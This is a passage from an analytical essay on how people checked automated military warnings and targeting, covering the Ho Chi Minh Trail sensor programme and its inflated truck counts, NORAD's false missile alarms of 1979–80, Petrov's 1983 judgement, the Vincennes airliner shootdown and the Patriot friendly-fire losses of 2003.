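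In the 1969–70 dry season, about 4 per cent of the sequences the centre processed reached the command post, and about an eighth of those, or one in 200 of all sequences processed, reached a spotter or strike aircraft. From October 1970 the centre could radio aircraft directly, and by March and April 1971 about 30 per cent of sequences reached aircraft. Project CHECO attributes the remaining failures to a lack of aircraft in the area or to crews already busy with other trucks.

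The bottleneck was therefore mostly after vetting, unlike in the earlier example of 20 overworked reviewers, so adding analysts would have achieved little. Nobody flew out to check whether the unused detections were correct, which left a gap in the evidence.

### The truck count

The Air Force reported 46,000 trucks destroyed or damaged over four dry seasons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail* (2005). Few people in Washington accepted this figure. Senate subcommittee staff wrote in 1971 that most officials, including Air Force officers, discounted the claims by about 30 per cent. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had a formula that cut pilots' claims by 75 per cent. Applying each discount to every season gives these totals.

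| Dry season | Air Force claim | Less 30 per cent | Less 75 per cent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |
| 1971–72 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| Total | 46,000 | 32,200 | 11,500 |

Neither discount was measured. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the 75 per cent discount arbitrary, and a flat rate cannot correct for a season in which crews exaggerated more than usual. The size of the truck fleet is a better check on the claims. Caine estimates that about 1,300 trucks were in Laos during the first campaign. In April 1969 the Air Force was reporting 44 trucks destroyed or damaged a day, which would equal that entire fleet in a month. The Senate staff noted that the latest annual claim greatly exceeded the US embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam. North Vietnam imported between 4,500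 and 8,000 trucks a year, or at most 32,000 over four years.

The Air Force and its defenders replied that the totals included damaged trucks, which crews could hit again after repairs, so the count might properly include the same truck more than once. They also argued that the CIA's information was not always accurate, that the Senate staff may have had political motives, and that cloud hid some successes. After 23 attacks one night in January 1970, crews reported four fires and one silenced gun. Photographs later indicated 19 destroyed trucks, though nobody could confirm that those attacks had hit them. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark found "a rough correspondence" between truck imports and claims, which he thought made the claims a reasonable basis for discussion but did not prove them.

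Mark's argument is fair for 1968–69, when the claim fell within the range of a year's imports. It is much harder to accept for 1970–71, when at least 12,000 of the 20,000 trucks would have had to come from existing stock or repeated hits. Imports also show only how many trucks North Vietnam could replace, since it would have needed to import trucks to expand its fleet even if it had lost very few. The true total was probably well below 46,000, but the evidence does not support a precise alternative.

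Enough supplies got through for North Vietnam to invade South Vietnam in March 1972. Brigadier General Richard Cross of Seventh Air Force admitted that the bombing had failed to prevent this, although some supplies may have built up over several years. North Vietnamese tanks had also come down the trail undetected. That is less surprising given that sensor strings covered only 3.5 per cent of the motorable routes in Laos in April 1971.

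General William Momyer, who had commanded Seventh Air Force, replied that the aim was never to stop the traffic entirely. He credited the bombing with holding North Vietnam to 11 or 12 divisions in the South, when it could otherwise have supported 18 to 20. The number of divisions is a better measure of success than the number of trucks destroyed, but Hanoi may have had other reasons to limit its forces. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official Air Force history, concludes that the Commando Hunt campaigns did no more than inconvenience the enemy.

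### Three errors behind one number

A total of destroyed trucks can hide three kinds of error. Aircraft can attack an empty road after a false detection, bombs can fail to stop a real truck, and crews can claim to have destroyed a truck that is still running or never existed. Better vetting would reduce false detections but would not fix bad aim or optimistic reporting.

The Air Force could find false detections only where someone looked at the road, and misses only where someone saw the bombs land. In Commando Bolt, nobody observed the results of 64 per cent of the fast-jet strikes up to mid-January 1970, and weather completely hid nearly 40 per cent of the results against trucks between July 1970 and March 1971. From October 1970 to April 1971, crews made 2,586 strikes on moving targets and reported 338 trucks destroyed, or about one for every eight strikes. Analysts considered these reports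 conservative. The strikes without a reported kill could have been false detections, misses or successes that nobody saw, and the totals do not separate them.

Traffic that continued past the sensors after an attack could suggest that trucks had survived, but only if the trucks were within a string of sensors when the bombs fell. Analysts also struggled to tell exploding bombs from exploding cargo or enemy activity. The Air Force considered this evidence but never recorded it as confirmed damage.

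False reports of success were the hardest to catch. For most strikes, the main evidence of a destroyed truck was what the crew saw from the air, usually at night. Crews also reported fires and secondary explosions, which are blasts from fuel or ammunition on the ground. These showed that something had burned, but not that it was a truck or that no other crew had already claimed it. Inspecting the wreck would have settled the matter, but GAO noted that commanders often had no troops to send or could not send them safely.

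The line between destroyed and damaged was also uncertain. Crews of the B-57G, a night bomber, claimed to have destroyed or damaged over 1,900 trucks in 1970–71, and listed fewer than 100 of them as only damaged. Project CHECO found the results "even more impressive" for that reason. But of the trucks that crews claimed after tips from the surveillance centre in March and April 1971, about 17 per cent were listed as only damaged. Different weapons or different reporting habits could equally explain the gap.

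### Judging the programme by its output

Truck counts became a standard way of judging aircraft, tactics and the sensor network. Caine compared November 1968 with November 1969 and found "clearcut improvements". Sensor activations had risen from 7,072 to 10,060, and trucks destroyed or damaged per sortie from 0.4 to 0.6. More activations, however, could mean more traffic, more sensors or more false alarms. Caine also reported that the supplies getting through had fallen from an estimated 29 tons a day to 12. That figure measures the campaign's aim much more directly, but such estimates relied heavily on the same sensors.

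The truck total was also a poor measure of what the sensor network contributed. The most successful aircraft, the AC-130 gunship, mostly found targets with its own equipment. It claimed 8.3 trucks per sortie at the peak of the last campaign, compared with 0.3 for fighters. In March and April 1971, tips from the centre preceded about a fifth of all claims, and Project CHECO cautioned that the crews might have found just as many trucks on their own. Similarly, the count of 1,000 targets that US forces hit on the first day of the 2026 Iran campaign does not show what AI added or whether the targets were correct.

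The demand for countable results also changed how people used the sensors. Early on, when microphones picked up activity in a suspected storage area, planners used photographs or visual reconnaissance to work out where to strike. In July 1971 the centre introduced a scheme that let it call strikes on acoustic evidence alone. Shields links the renewed interest in acoustic targeting to the centre's greater emphasis on programmes that could produce damage reports, rather than those that counted trucks or monitored roads. The scheme had led to only two strikes by the end of that month, both with unknown results, so it had little effect on the campaign. But it made an independent check optional when there were still no confirmed successes.

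The military shut down DART II in September 1970 because of its low count of confirmed enemy losses. In its year of operation, DART II produced 4,178 targets that its staff considered valid, but the confirmed losses were six dead, two bunkers and a handful of equipment. This did not establish that the detections were wrong, because the artillery was slow and the jungle hid what it hit. GAO concluded in 1971 that an objective evaluation of the sensor systems was not feasible. The wider programme had cost about $1.6 billion by then.

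To judge a single vetting decision, an investigator would need the sensor readings, the time the analyst spent on them, any other evidence the analyst consulted, and a way of knowing what was on the road. The campaign histories describe the procedure, the information available to analysts and the share of detections that went unused. They do not show what share of false detections the analysts caught, because there was normally no reason to send an aircraft to check a rejected detection. A season's total of 20,000 claimed trucks would not show how careful the analysts were either, because it also depended on how careful the crews were.

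## False alarms in missile warning, and why people caught them

The analysts who watched the Ho Chi Minh Trail rarely learned what had really been on the road. American officers who watched for Soviet nuclear missiles learned whether an alarm was false within about half an hour, because an intercontinental missile would have landed by then. They had only minutes to judge an alarm, yet in 1979 and 1980 they correctly concluded that the attacks on their screens weren't real, and a Soviet officer did the same in 1983.

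The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, collected the American missile warnings. Two senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), describe the system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's rocket motor, and ground radars tracked the missile some minutes later. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the newest radars also sent their data directly to these three command posts as well as to NORAD.

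Doubtful data led to a conference call. In a missile display conference, duty officers compared what they saw. A threat assessment conference added senior commanders and triggered steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

### November 1979: a test scenario on the live screens

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the backup centre showed a massive Soviet strike, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, says the screens showed 1,400 missiles. The false warning came from a test scenario that had entered the live system.

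The fullest official account is a report by the defence secretary, Harold Brown, to President Carter, attached to a White House memo by Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working and had detected no missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which Brown says dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data, so the two times may be measured from different moments.

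Ten fighters took off during the alarm, and so did the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, although the president was not aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. This is consistent with PBS's report that crews in the missile launch centres received a preliminary warning, but Kimball (2019) contradicts it, writing that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had the best information, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

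NORAD had been testing software on its operational computers after failing to get money for a separate test system, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Newspapers instead blamed the false alarm on someone loading the wrong tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person or a computer had caused it.

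Brown had assured Carter that new rules made a repeat impossible. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data again appeared as real data twice, on 5 and 6 March 1980. This time staff recognised the test data at once. A general was monitoring both tests, and before the second, NORAD had given every command post 72 hours' notice and opened a voice line to all of them.

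### June 1980: a chip that wrote twos

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, missiles appeared on the screens at SAC. The times below come from Brown's memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and some details come from Hart and Goldwater.

| Minutes after first alarm | On the screens | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC sees 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | SAC telephones NORAD, which has no sign of a launch |
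| Under 2 | | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2 to 6 | SAC's screen clears | Crews shut down engines but stay on board |
| 6 | SAC sees 2,020 missiles | |
| 12 | The Pentagon sees 200 missiles, then 220 that have supposedly already landed | The duty officer calls a display conference, then a threat assessment conference |
| 12 to 32 | | NORAD reports that there is no attack |
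| 32 | | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | | SAC ends its alert |

The president's command aircraft taxied into position for take-off and stopped there, according to a White House fact sheet circulated by Carter's national security adviser (Brzezinski 1980). A similar aircraft in the Pacific took off. Hart and Goldwater found that the Pentagon officer had called the higher conference mainly to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling the conference automatically started preparations for the Pacific aircraft's take-off, and the aircraft left after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

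NORAD kept its lines open by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens were correct, but its staff could not see what they were sending out.

Three days later NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. A software fix installed after the first alarm failed to block the bad data, so SAC's screens showed 2,000 missiles and its crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately declared that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes.

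In the best-known story about these alarms, Brzezinski got a 3 a.m. telephone call reporting 2,200 approaching missiles. One minute before he meant to call Carter, he got another call reporting that the other warning systems showed no launches. Robert Gates, who worked for Brzezinski and later ran the CIA, placed this in November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the 3 a.m. call much better. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the command centres had recognised the error within two or three minutes. If Gates had the rest of the story right, the White House was told of the alarm well before it was told of any doubts.

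GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributed the November and June failures to faulty procedures and too few software checks of outgoing messages, and rejected the theory that government purchasing rules were responsible. By then NORAD had a separate $16 million test centre, a screen that showed its outgoing messages, and line checks that no longer looked like attack warnings. GAO expected these changes to prevent a repeat, but warned that sensors could still report false launches because nobody can design a system for every exception.

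### How often a serious alarm was false

Hart and Goldwater published something rare, a count of every alarm conference over 18 months.

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Routine display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Display conferences on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

None of the 147 possible threats was an attack, so the system's precision in detecting attacks was zero. Duty officers resolved 143 of them (97 per cent) at the first stage, and four went further. GAO counts a fifth case, on 6 June, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, puts it below the level of a threat assessment conference.

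In one of the four, the sensors had correctly detected a launch. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the possible impact area of one of them seemed to include Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reports in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, once officers had established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

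The system's precision was zero because there was no attack for it to detect, so the figure does not show that the system was useless. But an officer had good reason to doubt any alarm. Serious false alarms came about 2.7 times a year. If the chance of a surprise attack was 1 in 1,000 a year, and an attack was certain to set off a serious alarm, the chance that any particular serious alarm was real would have been about 1 in 2,700.

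### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched several Minuteman missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. UPI (2019) attributes it to sunlight glaring off high clouds. The alarm came at a tense time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and an American presidential board later concluded that the United States may have put relations "on a hair trigger" that year, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

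The alarm is well established, but Petrov's reasoning is known from interviews he gave years later. He recalled that the computer showed one launch and then four more, that ground radar did not confirm them, and that he was far from certain. His best-known reason for doubting the alarm was that people who start a war "don't start it with only five missiles" (Global Issues, *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe*, 2019).

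That was a sensible inference but not an independent check, because it assumed how the Americans would attack. A war could have opened with a few missiles aimed at Moscow's command centres. The lack of radar detections was better evidence, though it was weak in the first minutes because ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Petrov's job was also to report attacks, not launch missiles. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had called the attack real, so the popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war goes too far.

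### What the officers had in their favour

The American officers had an independent check that hurried reviewers usually give up. It took them almost no time because the sensor readings were on the same boards as the computer's missile counts. If SAC had received only NORAD's processed messages, its staff could not have learned from them that the chip was broken, however long they studied them. The check also depended on knowing that the sensors showing no missiles were working, since a failed radar would show none either.

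Cross-checking could also work within a single type of sensor. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon indicated a submarine-launched missile heading for the sea off the coast. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, describes hearing NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left. The duty officer considered a higher alert but held back without knowing the cause of the alarm, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Hart and Goldwater later attributed the alarm to a falling rocket body, an explanation that Odom had found less probable two days after the event.

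Staged alerts let SAC react before anyone was sure a warning was real. It started its bombers' engines on any warning because planes on the ground had only minutes to escape, and it could shut the engines down again. Launching nuclear weapons could not be undone and required a presidential order, so confusion or silence would have left the missiles in their silos. The early steps also carried risk. In 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own screens and respond with another. An official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones, according to the National Security Archive.

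Waiting was also tolerable, at least for the decision to retaliate. Missile submarines at sea would survive a first strike, so a president who waited for explosions could still respond. The pressure to hurry came mainly from the land-based missiles, which an attack might destroy in their silos. By 1979, American planners had recently added an option to launch these missiles on warning of an attack. Odom objected in a memo that the warning systems were "just not good enough" for this (National Security Archive, 2019). Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, also argued that the option weakened the earlier safeguard of confirming an attack before launching. If he was right, planners had given up some of the time available for checking, even though incoming missiles were no faster than before.

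### Did they get lucky?

These cases ended well, and if one had ended in nuclear war, probably nobody would have compiled the statistics. Hart and Goldwater's count partly addresses this selection bias because it includes every conference in the period, not just the famous ones. But four serious alarms are very few, and a system with a one in four chance of disaster at each alarm would still get through all four without one about a third of the time.

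Scott Sagan argued that timing also helped. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he thought officers might have reacted more strongly if an alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. This is plausible. If the chance of an attack in a given week rose to 1 per cent, and false alarms still came about once every 20 weeks, a serious alarm would have a one in six chance of being real, which is too high for an officer to dismiss it just because attacks were rare.

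Independent sensors would still help in such a week. Suppose that working satellites and radars would all miss a mass attack only 1 time in 1,000. If they showed nothing, the chance that the alarm was real would fall from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 5,000. The later alarms also came at tense times, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the loss of the Korean airliner, though neither was as serious a crisis as Cuba in 1962.

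The officers were also lucky in June 1980 because the chip produced different numbers at different command posts, in an order that made no sense for an attack. Hart and Goldwater list both oddities, along with the fact that the sensors had detected no attack, as the reasons everyone disbelieved the data. If the fault had sent the same believable number to every post, the officers would have had only the sensors to show that the alarm was false. The November alarm came close to that, since a test scenario is meant to look like an attack, and checking the sensors was enough. It is therefore better evidence than the June alarms that the checking worked.

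Strong evidence supports Sagan's other criticism, that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of the way they had built the system. Test data got into the live system again four months after Brown had ruled that out, and the first repair of the June fault lasted three days.

The perfect record also doesn't show that the officers would have recognised a real attack, because an officer who called every alarm false without looking at the screen would have had the same record. The documents show that these officers did look, and in March 1980 they correctly identified real missiles. But they never faced an attack, so we don't know whether they would have believed the warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data, and Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a true one. After June,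 SAC's duty officers had new instructions to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. That made another false start less likely, but in a real attack it would have used up some of the few minutes the bombers had to get away.

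## Accident investigations: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

The officers who dismissed the false missile warnings had accurate sensor readings and believed them. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, also had accurate readings but shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after software wrongly reported incoming missiles.

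### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes was in the Persian Gulf to protect shipping during the Iran-Iraq War. Its Aegis system, which linked radar, computers and missiles, could track many aircraft at once but left people to judge each one's type. Commanders had told captains they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners also used.

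That morning a helicopter from the Vincennes reported that Iranian gunboats had fired on it. The Vincennes and a frigate went after the boats and opened fire at 9:43. Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, and flew towards the ships. The sequence below comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led.

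| Local time | Nautical miles from the ship | Events |
|---|---:|---|
| 9:47 | 47 | Radar detects the airliner |
| 9:49 | | The ship starts sending warnings on a military distress frequency |
| 9:50 | 40 | Warnings start on the civilian distress frequency. The crew hear that the aircraft is an F-14. A gun jams, and the ship turns hard at 30 knots to use another |
| 9:51 | 28 | The captain reports that he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. His superior agrees but tells him to warn it first |
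| 9:52 | 20 | The captain holds fire. The airliner climbs through 10,000 feet |
| 9:53 | 15 to 16 | Another US ship sends the last warning. A crew member reports that the aircraft is descending, and the captain decides to fire |
| 9:54 | 8 | Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

The captain, William Rogers, learned of a possible air threat about four minutes before he decided to fire. For most of that time he was watching the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute for the final decision.

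### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

| | Aegis recording | Crew reports |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A code in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use | A code in Mode II, which only military aircraft use |
| Altitude | Climbing from take-off until the missiles hit | Descending rapidly in the last half minute |
| Route | Inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3 or 4 miles off the centre line | Off its route and moving into position to attack |

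The identification error began with a query to the airliner's transponder, a device that answers radio signals with an identifying code. The operator had aimed the query at the area around Bandar Abbas. The operator had to move that area by hand to follow the airliner, so the answer may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The military code appeared only once. All nine consoles tracking the airliner showed Mode III, according to the fact-checking site Snopes.

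Two people came close to correcting the mistake. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. Another asked a sailor to check the airline schedule, which was an independent check. Cox (2018) explains in *The Fog of War* that the sailor found no matching flight partly because the room was dark, the schedule was in a different time zone and the flight was late.

The altitude error is harder to understand. The sailor who reported the descent had a readout at his station that would have shown the aircraft climbing. He repeated the report as the aircraft came closer, eventually shouting. Three others agreed with him, but it is unclear whether any of them reached that conclusion independently. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him. The large screens that senior officers watched could not show altitude as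 it changed.

Cox adds a cause that involves the computer. Rogers asked about the aircraft by its original track number, 4474. By then Aegis had matched the airliner to another ship's track, 4131, and given 4474 to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. Someone correctly answered that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. This could explain how Rogers heard a false report without anyone misreading a number, but it less easily explains the sailor's repeated warnings.

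### Stress and expectation

Fogarty brought in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the witnesses' memories differed from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure they know what is happening reject information that doesn't fit and misperceive the rest. The sailor had no doubt that an F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings, and he may have expected it to dive. Crist thought scenario fulfillment, together with fatigue and combat stress, was the most reasonable explanation. This explanation is plausible, but the specialists arrived after the hearings had ended and were explaining a single event whose outcome they already knew. Their account cannot show how much of the error came from stress and how much from expectation.

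The crew had reason to expect an attack because F-14s had been flying from Bandar Abbas and the ship was already in a gunfight. But ten civilian flights were due to leave the same airport that day. Iranian fighters had rarely attacked ships since August 1986, and the investigators found no record of an F-14 bombing one. Going by base rates, the aircraft was therefore more likely to be an airliner, although the gunfight made a military flight more likely than usual.

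The officers who reviewed Fogarty's report disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the final report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any single error had decided the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label the crew would still have classed the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile" and probably acted in the same way. If Crowe was right, the underlying problem was how the crew classified aircraft. They treated an aircraft as hostile if it came from that airport, flew towards the ship and did not answer the ship's warnings. An innocent airliner could do all of this, especially if its pilots were busy talking to air traffic control, and the Vincennes sent no warnings on those frequencies.

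Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, correctly judged that the aircraft was not a threat. It was climbing steadily, was not giving off the radar signals of an F-14 and did not react when he pointed his missile radar at it. But he assumed that the Vincennes crew, with their better radar, knew more than he did, so he did not pass on his judgement.

### Criticism of the Navy inquiry

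The inquiry corrected several false statements Crowe had made soon after the shooting. He had said the airliner was diving and outside its corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the inquiry blamed the operators, not Aegis. Yet the Pentagon disciplined nobody. Crist had given the air-threat adviser a letter of censure, but the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

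Critics objected more to what the first public version of the report left out. The Vincennes had entered Iranian waters against standing orders, pursuing boats that were not attacking merchant ships at the time. That version concealed the ship's position, and Crowe had told reporters that the ship was in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. He had also argued that Iran bore the main responsibility because it had started the gunfight. Cox thinks the shots near the helicopter were probably a warning.

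The omission affects the analysis of time pressure as well as blame. Rogers could not slow the airliner down, but the gunfight that distracted him was partly his own choice. Starting the timeline an hour before take-off shows why he had so little attention to spare, as well as how little time he had. Some captains nearby held this view. Cox shares much of the criticism but considers Fogarty's account of the shooting itself accurate. Fogarty had no flight recorder or wreckage from Iran, so he could not establish whether the pilots heard the warnings.

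Carlucci promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe also wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and a senior officer to confirm any important late report. These were sensible responses to the altitude error, but Crowe believed Rogers would probably have fired even without it. If so, the changes would not have helped much.

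### The Tornado

In 2003 Patriot's main job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, but its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Late on 22 March, a Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards a base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's transponder, got no reply and fired, killing both men aboard.

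The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists the safeguards that failed or were missing:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
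- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. They might have revealed a friendly aircraft if that part of the transponder still worked.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air picture.
- The planners who set the return routes had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were.

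The Ministry of Defence gives the crew about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report (Hawley, 2007), puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the event. The British board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

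American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the American investigation blamed the transponder failure and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted those rules among the causes. Its explanation is better because it shows why one failed transponder was enough to make a friendly jet a target.

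### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, the pilot of a US F-16 thought an enemy radar had targeted the plane and fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. In this case, a person misidentified the target.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left Patriot's software in automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone intervenes, but put the launchers on standby. On 2 April the software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) attributes to electromagnetic interference. The battalion's tactical director ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Since the software was still in automatic mode, it fired as soon as a launcher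 was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile with its radar, but found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 instead and hit it, killing him.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes what the crew saw, based on unnamed sources. Riggs, a television reporter, had travelled with the battalion but left before the shooting. In his account, the screen showed a missile heading for the battery and indicated that several batteries were tracking it. The crew could have opened another page to check whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or a plane, but the interceptors launched before anyone did. The other batteries seemed to confirm the threat, but they were not independent checks if interference was also affecting their radars.

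On another battery's screen, about 100 miles farther south, the F/A-18 flying with White's appeared as a missile. The battery's officers had orders to launch, but they had more time, and they examined the flight data and held fire.

Accounts of the fatal launch differ. In Hawley's version, the launch followed automatically from the order to make the launchers ready. A 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, describes an operator who approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny". The military's published summary mentioned only a breach of procedure in readying the launchers. The battalion's data recorders were not working, so there were no recordings like the Vincennes tapes to settle the question.

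If Hawley is right, standby was a poor form of review by consent. Nothing could fire until someone acted, but the required action looked like a preparatory step, so the director approved a launch without realising it.

Riggs had already seen other false tracks in Kuwait before the invasion, and once a contractor burst in shouting at the crew not to shoot. According to an internal Army document that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan had already had the same problem, but nobody had told the units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines.

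### Two of eleven

American units made 11 Patriot engagements during the invasion. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the Army's engagements were friendly fire. NBC News counts 22 Patriot missiles, but this percentage is based on engagements, each of which can use more than one interceptor.

Eleven engagements is a very small sample. If each had the same independent chance of hitting a friendly aircraft, two out of 11 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. One friendly engagement fewer would have made the rate 10 per cent, and one more would have made it 25 per cent. Commanders also changed their procedures after the first accident, so the 11 engagements did not all happen under the same conditions. The 18 per cent rate in this campaign is therefore only a rough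 guide to what to expect in another.

Coalition aircraft also flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,500 flights. This rate and the 18 per cent figure describe the same two accidents, although the rate per flight sounds far safer. Because there were only nine missiles to detect among 41,000 friendly flights, a false alarm rate of 0.005 per cent was enough to reduce the precision of the launches to 82 per cent.

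None of these figures includes the false tracks that crews rejected, so the 18 per cent is the share of launches that were wrong, not the share of false alarms that crews missed. Riggs reports hundreds of false tracks during the war. If that is correct, people or other safeguards stopped nearly all of them, though many may never have met the conditions for firing. Riggs's sources say that on the day after White's death, the same battery's screen showed 15 missiles at once. The crew had authority to fire and had lost contact with the battalion's command centre, but they held fire because they no longer trusted the system.

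### The Defense Science Board's verdict

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found three weaknesses that were not specific to any one crew. The encrypted identification system "performed very poorly". Exercises had already revealed this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air defence systems shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board recommended more operator control, better identification and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

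The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Crews had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, and the ninth was probably successful too. None of the nine caused damage or deaths. Patriots did not engage 14 other Iraqi missiles, and the Arms Control Association found no official explanation for nine of those, although at least three may have posed no threat. The board's verdict is therefore fair only for the missiles that Patriot engaged.

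Patriot's success against ballistic missiles is a good reason not to require slow human approval for every launch, because people can also die when an interception comes late. But the missing codes, the absent communications equipment and the misunderstanding about standby did nothing to help crews hit a ballistic missile, so the success does not mean that losing friendly aircraft was necessary to stop the missiles.

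### Hawley's case about training

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led a study of the two shootdowns at the request of Army Major General Michael Vane in 2004. Vane described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and warned in 1992 against relying on its automatic mode. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", even if the crew can formally overrule it.

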